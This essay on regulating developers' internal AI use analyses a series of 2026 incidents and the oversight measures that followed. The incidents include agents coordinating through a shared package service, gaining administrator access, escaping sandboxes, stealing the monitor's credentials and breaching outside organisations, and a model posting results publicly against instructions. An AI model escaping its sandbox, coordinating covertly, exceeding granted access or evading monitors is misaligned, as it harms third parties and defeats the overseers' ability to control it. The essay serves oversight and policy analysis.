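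A better argument for flexibility is that methods of measuring AI risk change quickly. If legislators had written a reporting form in 2023, it might have centred on effective compute, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had dropped as a trigger for testing by 2025. Companies might have kept filling in the form while doing their useful risk assessment by other methods. Kwon and Casper are also concerned that detailed reports could leak trade secrets and that broad rules could burden harmless research.

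These arguments support leaving the method of assessment open, but they are much weaker against asking for basic facts, such as which models are in internal use, which units run them, what access they have, how much of their activity a monitor examines and which services they share. The company needs these facts for its own management, and they would still be useful if it changed its tests. The Basel Committee's principles on risk data make a similar distinction. New York could try this first, since its office can make rules.

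### A guide to writing the reports

Three months after a law takes effect, a safety team must submit a report, even if no one has told it what a good one looks like. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most detailed attempt to help. It proposes one standard that companies could use for California, New York and the EU. The guide is mainly for evaluation and safety teams, but also for regulators and auditors who want to recognise a good report.

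The guide combines three risk factors with two threat vectors, the routes by which internal use could lead to harm. One vector is the insider threat, where a person inside the company misuses a model. Harm requires all three factors and at least one vector. As with means, motive and opportunity in a criminal case, removing any one of the three factors should prevent the harm. A company that can't be sure what a model will try to do may still be able to limit what the model can reach.

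Maheshwari and colleagues recommend indicators to report for each of the six combinations of factor and vector. The company would also describe its safeguards and the remaining risk. Regulators would receive most of the information about insider threats in confidence, since a public account of how a company monitors its staff could help someone avoid detection.

Whenever a company put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, it would have to argue in a report that the model is safe to deploy. This is considerably better than quarterly reporting, under which the regulator might read about a model's internal use only after its release. The guide gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If reporting dates are thirteen weeks apart, there is about a 54% chance that none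 falls within a given six-week period.

Maheshwari and colleagues also advise that reports can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This saves work and is sensible when one model is far ahead of the others, but such a report doesn't cover the whole company. In a made-up example, two closely monitored teams use a company's newest model, while eight teams run 20,000 agents on last year's model through one shared service. A report on the newest model could be accurate and thorough without mentioning the service. The company might decide that the older model carries the higher risk, but it would first need to compare the units, and the report would still cover only one of the two models.

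The guide also reads the EU rules more broadly than Kwon and Casper do. Maheshwari and colleagues treat the Code as requiring reports on internal use, much as the state laws do. A company that followed the guide would not have to guess which reading is right.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The third major version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, extended the company's reporting beyond single models. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, as well as a system card for each model. The report is meant to explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in use fit together, and to judge the overall level of risk. Outside experts review it in some circumstances.

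Aggregate risk fits more naturally in a regular report on the company than in a system card. If three teams begin to depend on the same package service between two model releases, there is no obvious reason to mention it in either system card. A periodic report could include the change even if there is no new model. It can also revisit an older model that has gained permissions since its release.

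A report can judge overall risk without considering how the risks combine. A company could assess its models one at a time, find each risk low, and conclude that the overall risk is low. As with the ten sandbox reports in the invented example, this would not show whether the failures could happen together. To combine the risks, a report has to name the models in internal use, including variants that will never be sold, and the units that run them. It then has to work through what would happen if something they share failed, such as a monitor, a set of credentials or a team of reviewers.

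Alongside the Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It treats these plans as public goals and grades its own progress. This lets staff aim for things they may not achieve. However, a company can miss a goal without breaking a commitment, so a research team facing a deadline has less reason to worry about a missed goal than about a rule that would stop its project.

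Risk Reports might also improve the legal summaries. A company that has already written a serious account of its internal risks can summarise it for a state office with little extra work. If the summary left out a problem described in the full report, the company could struggle to argue that it had acted in good faith.

### Federal proposals to replace the state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

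The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. But the bill's ban applies only to deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could refuse to take part and keep using a model internally without triggering the ban.

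Anthropic made a more recent proposal, a draft federal bill. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described the leaked draft in late 2026 and criticised the company for circulating it privately. The draft would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin thinks it would undo most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would probably also end the confidential summaries of internal use.

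The draft would also create a dedicated federal power to halt the training of a model, which the state laws lack. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would need to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

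Those conditions would be especially hard to meet for an internal model, because the evidence would be inside the company. Regulators would need detailed, recent information about what the model could do and which systems it could reach, and a short quarterly summary would rarely be enough. How useful the stopping power is therefore depends heavily on what developers must report.

A single federal law has some merit. Three state offices are about to receive nearly the same summaries, and one well-staffed federal office could probably examine them better than a lone adviser in California. Wiblin also accepts that Anthropic has reason to fear giving a hostile administration broad discretion over it. But he objects that if the Commerce Secretary declined to act, nobody else could. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, which would keep one legal standard without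 relying on one official.

Anthropic defended the draft and said it would rewrite the part about state laws. According to Wiblin, the company had so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether developers have a way to shut models down, but not to let states order a developer to shut one down.

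## The 2026 incidents and what central teams knew

The laws on internal use work only if a developer knows what its own models are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to discover that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, although some of its staff had seen early signs in May and June. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and a post from the same day, so it is largely the company's own account of what its staff knew.

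### What staff saw in May and June

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes. Many of these had no internet access, and OpenAI did not intend agents on separate tasks to communicate. But agents could fetch software from an internal package service called Artifactory and write files to it.

On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

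The earliest awareness inside the company that OpenAI has reported is that one team saw some of the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's own wording supports. Some research jobs were allowed to fetch web pages through a different service, so a team that saw an agent online could reasonably have blamed a wrong setting.

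On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July break-in. Still, anyone who had seen both events would have known that agents in two projects were accessing outside systems without permission.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

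Their advice is easier to understand given that the test was a hacking evaluation, which is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A network alert during one is therefore weak evidence of trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a hundred of these evaluations has gone wrong, and that an alert goes off in 90% of those and in half of the normal ones. An alert then raises the chance of trouble from 1% to just under 2%.

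The message board was much stronger evidence. If agents that should be isolated are found writing to one another in 90% of evaluations that have gone wrong but only 1% of normal ones, finding a board raises the chance that an evaluation has gone wrong from 1% to about 48%. Nobody knows the true figures, but the responders had seen the agents cooperating secretly, which was not part of the test. Agents had also gained administrator access to the package service the day before the alert, but responders did not discover this access until 5 July.

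It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation themselves. OpenAI writes that they "advised" against it, and its later plans include deciding who may pause an activity and who may restart it.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service crashed it. Staff investigating the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. As a response to a compromised server, this was quick and fairly thorough, but it also inadvertently erased the message board.

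According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at this point that the board existed, or what communication between the agents meant. Responders had identified a message board in the same service eight days earlier, so the information had reached the company's security responders but not their leaders. This is worse than a research team not reporting something odd, because combining such reports is part of a central function's job.

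The leaders lacked information that mattered for the repair. Rebuilding the server would solve most of the problem if agents had simply broken into it, but if they had learned to look for one another through anything they shared, they could communicate through the rebuilt server too. The model that later led the attack had trained while the first board was in use. When OpenAI reviewed one of its training runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication had increased as training went on. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. A security team could not have removed those habits by rebuilding the service, so somebody who understood the training needed to take part in the decision to restart.

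OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents joined the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's small team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope, so METR did not check the company's account of who had missed the warnings. OpenAI did hire the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

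### How OpenAI found out

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

A central team can have the information and authority it needs and still act more slowly than AI agents. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July because agents were now attacking the company's own research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials, and took control of a research cluster.

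At first nobody connected this alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside account, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and that its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials anyway, but it could confirm the connection quickly because Hugging Face had already investigated and had findings to compare, which a smaller victim might not have had.

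In its first public notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and said that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. Six days later they found another version of the model still running, with little traffic. The company was searching for the model and had every reason to hurry, but it still did not have a complete list of where the model was in use.

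### How one credential joined separate teams

Many research jobs at OpenAI were designed to use the same credential for the package service. Every job needed the same software, and sharing a credential meant nobody had to issue and track thousands of separate logins. But it also gave unrelated jobs the same permissions on the service, so an agent in one project could leave a file where an agent in another would find it. In the early weeks, agents did not need to exploit any flaw to do this.

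The shared credential also spread the effects of a flaw. In June, agents found a way to turn this ordinary login, which many other jobs held, into administrator access. Sharing a login probably makes investigation harder too, because the service's records show the same user whichever team's agent is responsible. Cancelling the login interrupts every team that uses it.

Communication between agents can raise the expected number of failures, whereas sharing a service in the invented example of ten sandboxes left it unchanged. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out by itself. If the agents are isolated, about 1.2 of them get out on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. If that agent can tell all the others, the average rises to about 840. No agent has become more capable, and a team that tested its own agents one at a time would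 still measure one in a thousand.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July. The rebuilt service remained a shared dependency after the login was replaced. Agents could still reach it and soon found another way to leave messages there without the credential.

Later events also crossed team boundaries. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. A risk assessment of that evaluation could have described the model and its sandbox accurately without mentioning the keys. Agents had also tampered with a stored component that other evaluation jobs could have loaded, although OpenAI found no sign that any did.

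The model also linked the teams, because it carried what it had learned in training into an evaluation that used a rebuilt service and new credentials. A map of shared infrastructure would not have shown this connection. A central safety function also needs to know which models trained in an environment later found to be faulty, and where those models run now.

### What OpenAI concedes and what reviewers find missing

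OpenAI conceded in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its post of the same day, it wrote "should have" and accepted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The stronger wording seems right for 27 June, when responders had the main facts. Whether it also fits May is harder to judge without knowing how the team that saw the activity interpreted it.

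The company also concedes that its monitoring did not cover the evaluations in this incident. Before July, it had systems that checked models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought, for signs of trouble in many of its largest training runs and most internal coding work.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring specifically to catch the behaviour it had found in this incident, so this is an easy test. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June a different tool alerted the right people, and they understood much of what they saw, but the evaluation continued.

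Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI gives almost none of the models' own words and none of its employees' reasoning. The employees' reasoning matters more for group-wide oversight, because the changes needed would depend on whether the on-call staff thought the sandbox was working, whether they felt able to stop another team's work, and whether anybody had told them about what happened in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

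Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) are harsher. Jake Williams argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the package service and still did not add monitoring that would catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did respond to the problem, closing the known routes on 5 and 6 July. But Williams's point about monitoring is strong, because the team had just learned that agents would attack this service and could not be sure it had found every flaw. Watching the service closely for a week would have been an easy precaution.

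Executives may have had a more general warning. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, based on messages seen by The New York Times, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and according to the employees, the company added no new security measures. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously. The employees are anonymous and the emails are not public, so this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own admissions. If the account is accurate, senior people knew about the monitoring gap even though they knew nothing of the message board.

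OpenAI has also changed its account as it looked further back. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference in early August traced the origins to 7 May. Three weeks after the talk, the company listed a file that agents had written to the package service on 20 April. In October it was still reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations they had affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). More early signs may therefore emerge, including some that nobody noticed at the time.

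### How long the other cases took

The Hugging Face incident has by far the best record of who knew what. For most other incidents, the public knows the disclosure date and roughly when the event took place.

OpenAI's long-horizon model, an unreleased model that had drawn attention in May for its mathematics, caused a separate incident. Staff told it to keep some benchmark results private, but it reached the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July. Transformer calculates that it had happened at least ten weeks earlier, by about 11 May. In the meantime, OpenAI had publicised the model's mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour.

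The warning had an effect inside the company. Staff recorded the misbehaviour, withdrew the model although colleagues found it useful, and later brought it back for internal use with better safeguards. Without the date of the withdrawal, it is impossible to tell whether staff took a day or two months to act. If the security staff knew about the GitHub post by late May, they had a recent example of an internal model getting online against instructions, and should have taken the second team's observation more seriously.

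Another victim of the July agents became public only after OpenAI's first notice. On 9 July, the agents had broken into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief confirmed the break-in on 28 July.

Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and that the tests went back to April, so the earliest break-in may have gone undisclosed for three to four months. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. News of the Hugging Face break-in may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records, although the timing does not prove it.

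Meta and Google have also disclosed cases in which models under test attacked outside systems. Axios mentions Meta's in its 26 August report, and DT Next also mentions Google's. According to DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not know their models were carrying out the attacks.

OpenAI has since disclosed further incidents. The Associated Press reported in September that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run, and the company had publicly described the event by 25 September. By then it had expanded its monitoring and was under far more scrutiny, and either could explain the shorter delay.

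| Case | Date of the event (2026) | First awareness in the company | Central recognition | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Messages from 12 May, internet from 26 May | About 26 May, in one team | 20 July | 5 August |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, but not yet linked to Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
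| OpenAI: Modal's customer | 9 July | Unknown | Unknown | 28 July, by Modal |
| OpenAI: long-horizon model and GitHub | By about 11 May | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September | Unknown | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
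| Meta: outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August |
| Google: outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By late September |

At OpenAI, what one team had seen on about 26 May became clear to the people running the response 55 days later. Outsiders cannot calculate this figure for most of the other cases. A company might have been unaware of the event for the whole delay, which would call for better monitoring, or it might have known within an hour and spent three months deciding what to say, which would call for a deadline on disclosure.

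The table is also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track such events systematically. OpenAI has the most rows partly because it has published the most, and a developer with no rows may not have looked for incidents.

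### Why the warnings failed

Sometimes central teams receive no signal because nobody is monitoring the relevant work. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI had no chain-of-thought monitoring on the evaluations involved, and its security tool did not alert anyone to the attack on Hugging Face. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are probably further examples, if the companies really did not know. The obvious remedy is more monitoring, as long as it covers evaluation and research teams as well as the main coding platform.

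In late May, a team saw part of the problem, but its observation did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. More monitoring would not have helped much, since people had already noticed. They needed somewhere to report an event that had done no damage, and someone had to compare it with reports from other teams. News of the message board that responders found on 27 June spread further than the May observation, but it still did not reach the leaders handling the crash eight days later.

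On 27 June, people in the relevant role saw the signal and judged it minor. The executives in The New York Times' account made a similar judgement about the missing monitoring, or at least thought it less urgent than the release date. As with the limit breaches at Credit Suisse, a rule fixed in advance would have left less to judgement. For example, an evaluation could stop whenever agents that should be isolated communicate, and resume only once someone outside the team has explained the communication. Such a rule would interrupt harmless work fairly often, because agents leave stray files for many reasons.

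These causes can be hard to tell apart in a real case, and fixing one may expose another. If OpenAI had monitored the evaluations in June, its on-call staff would have received more alerts and might have become more inclined to dismiss them. That could happen quickly, judging by Anthropic's 100,000 flagged transcripts a week.

The warning on 27 June probably gave OpenAI a better chance than the other two to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. It came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders already knew about the message board. But halting the evaluations in June would have prevented the attack only if staff had used the time to find out why agents on separate tasks were writing to one another. OpenAI did halt the evaluations around 5 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

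## Safety controls built into shared compute, August to November 2026

OpenAI's first halt, in early July, lasted about two days and dealt mainly with one package service. After tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, the company began building controls into the clusters its research teams share, so that a central team could monitor and stop jobs without help from the people running them. When another agent got online in September, the new monitoring raised an alert in about 12 minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

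### What a shared cluster makes possible

On a shared cluster, every team's jobs send requests to inference engines, the software that runs trained models on the processors to produce output. Whoever controls the engines can see how much compute each job uses, have a monitor check what the model is doing, and refuse further requests. These controls work even if the team's code has no shutdown function or the team's manager wants to continue.

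The drawback is that a fault in something every machine uses can affect every team at once. In December 2024 OpenAI installed a new telemetry service to collect measurements from its machines and give it a better view of its systems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Willison, the service's configuration made every machine send demanding requests at the same time, which overwhelmed the software that manages most of the company's large clusters. Services kept running on stored address records at first, but began to fail as the records expired over the next 20 minutes. A safety monitor that covers every job has a similarly wide reach.

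It can also be hard to tell from a cluster's official purpose who depends on it. In July 2025 OpenAI deployed a faulty change to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. The cluster also managed some customer traffic, so ChatGPT's search function had many more errors for about 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Neither outage made a model dangerous, but a fault in a safety control could spread through a cluster in the same way.

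### Restoring research one workload at a time

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training and later restored it with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume and whether it needed changes first.

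This restart was more careful than the one on 7 July. Reviewing each workload individually requires someone to check what it can reach, and should give the central function a list of workloads. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, while it tested and strengthened its research systems. On 18 August, its largest planned frontier training run was still on hold.

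OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, permissions that a person or program holds whether or not a task needs them. Both changes limit what one compromised job can affect. Its August technical report also describes two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. The second layer adds less protection if both rely on the same settings.

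OpenAI applied its strictest rules to cybersecurity work and to Astra, a new model that it thought might have reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. Many workloads remained paused in mid-August because their environments did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secured environments first, which was sensible because a long halt also delays the research that could show when it is safe to continue.

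### Monitoring research runs as well as coding

OpenAI told reporters that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue told the magazine that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". Under the old approach, a team's work could go unmonitored if OpenAI had classed it as lower risk, even when the team's agents had tools.

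The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. Since 7 August they have also covered all other use of Astra with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in every internal deployment that used tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These rules cover most of the work where a capable agent could do damage, although a large number of agents running on an older model could still fall outside them.

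Business Today describes the system as layered. Small detectors look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. If they find one, reviewer models examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can then read the whole transcript before deciding whether a person should look. Only a small part of the activity therefore gets the more intensive checks. Reading whole transcripts helps because a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks harmless alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) records that the company had added whole-session monitoring to its long-running model before restoring limited internal access.

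OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something concerning. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second limit is the bigger change because it determines what happens when staff are unsure. Under the new rule, the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June would have needed a convincing reason to do so. But these are limits on what staff should do, and the time limit for the alert starts only when the monitor detects something. In late August OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff did not respond.

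Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks it is becoming harder to monitor models by reading their reasoning. In an essay that The Next Web summarises, he says that this reasoning now mixes with communication the company has to supervise, that models are getting better at manipulating it, and that they can do more without putting it into words. Checking a model's internal activity may help with the last problem, but detectors can miss things too.

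### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. The increase in a company's total compute depends on how much of that compute is monitored. If monitored inference used 30% of a company's processors, monitoring it would take another 6% of the original total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what share it monitors, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for OpenAI.

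Other developers can still use the figure for planning, since it suggests that a company can monitor a large amount of agent activity without doubling its inference bill. However, the figure comes from OpenAI and covers one design at one time. A system that sends more activity to its expensive reviewers would cost more, and a company could lower the percentage by making its reviews less thorough.

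### The replay and the September incident

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. With that alert, staff could have taken the full 30 minutes to investigate and still paused the agents more than 29 hours before the breach.

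Like the estimate in OpenAI's August report, this result benefits from hindsight, and the company ran the test itself. A stronger test would use incidents the designers had not seen and have an outsider measure the time until the activity actually stopped.

The incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions, was closer to such a test. OpenAI had given the agent a search task that it was supposed to do offline. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a person acknowledged it in about three minutes. The training run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert, about two hours past the limit that applies when staff can't rule out a real breach.

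OpenAI blamed the delay on confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run automatically. Automatic controls can make people slower to act if they assume the system has already dealt with the problem. In this case the alert reached a person almost at once, so more sensitive detectors would not have fixed the main delay.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and the monitoring detected it. OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. Other safety cases may well have relied on the same network restrictions, so if OpenAI had stopped only one run, it would not have known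 whether those safety cases still held.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a halt that it says lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count seems to start on 20 September, when the affected run stopped, and some of the other work may have stopped later. During the halt, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its research systems so that staff could fix the weaknesses the agents found.

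After July, OpenAI kept some network connections to shared services for metrics, logging and authentication (identity checks). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". A central function can't remove every connection, because it needs logs and identity checks to see what teams are doing. It has to protect the remaining connections at least as well as the research jobs.

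OpenAI also claimed that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, which persistent agents may find. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

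On 29 September, during the halt, OpenAI published suggested practices for reinforcement learning. They include storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert, according to The Indian Express. Such transcripts would help investigators work out what happened even if an agent or employee tried to change the record. But the practices cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out employees' ordinary internal use of models.

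### A stop control in the inference layer

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs from getting any more output from a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, it registers with Control Room and receives an identifier that links it to an approved safety case. Inference engines check that identifier before answering the job's requests. If a person or a monitor orders the job to stop, Control Room marks it as stopped and the engines refuse its later requests.

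OpenAI put the shutdown control in the inference engines because research code varies between teams and changes often. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. With the control there, teams don't have to write their own shutdown procedures, and a mistake in a team's code shouldn't prevent a stop. The job's other code may keep running after the model stops, so responders could still have to clean up.

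OpenAI says Control Room ends model output at most 35 seconds after a stop order. In September, the delay before anyone stopped the run was hundreds of times longer. Control Room should make the technical part of stopping much faster, but the 35 seconds start only once somebody decides to stop. The company now lets monitors order some stops themselves, which could remove the confusion that delayed staff in September if everybody knows which alerts lead to these stops.

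If Control Room stops working, the engines reject all requests until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. A fault like the telemetry failure of 2024 could therefore stop research across the company, but it would not leave agents running with no way to stop them. That seems the right choice for dangerous work. But it makes Control Room's reliability important to safety, because researchers who lose a day's work every month will press managers for exceptions.

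Control Room also gives the central function a register of research jobs. If the register recorded which model each job used, staff could quickly find every running version of a faulty model, which OpenAI struggled to do in July. Staff could also look for all safety cases that depend on one assumption, such as a sandbox having no internet access.

The register is only as useful as the safety cases in it. In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", but by November it required an approved one for every research workload that runs agents. Such a rule can produce careful arguments or a standard form that everyone copies. CIOL reports that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, no count of how often it has stopped a job and no figures on false alarms. At launch, Control Room already covered frontier research, and OpenAI expected to add the remaining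 research workloads within days. Customer-facing models have separate controls.

### Anthropic's measures in August

At the start of August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web. But on 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

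These positions can be partly reconciled, because a company can stop its riskiest tests and continue the rest of its work. A narrow pause costs less and is easier to repeat, but it is enough only if the company knows which activities share the fault. OpenAI's experience in September suggests that a company may need a wider halt while it finds out. Anthropic's condition that its safeguards hold also requires someone with the authority to decide that they no longer do.

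### Who gets compute, and on what terms

OpenAI has said more about who may run a job than about how it divides processors between teams. A team needs an approved safety case to run agents in research, which is different from needing one to receive compute, so a team whose job fails the safety review could keep its processors and use them for something else.

After OpenAI decided on 7 August to move Astra into more secure environments, the processors allocated to Astra-class models across the company fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the processors in the comparison fell from about 25% to 11%, while the total number of processors fell by about 2%.

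The Next Web treats this as a sign that a restriction inside one company achieves little. That is too harsh if the purpose was to keep Astra out of insecure environments, because Astra's allocation fell sharply. It is a fair warning for a board that wants to slow the company's research as a whole. Moving work to less capable models can also take it below the threshold for compulsory monitoring, so the safety function should check where the processors were reassigned.

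OpenAI's promise to its alignment researchers shows how hard it is to reserve compute for safety. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. That month, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

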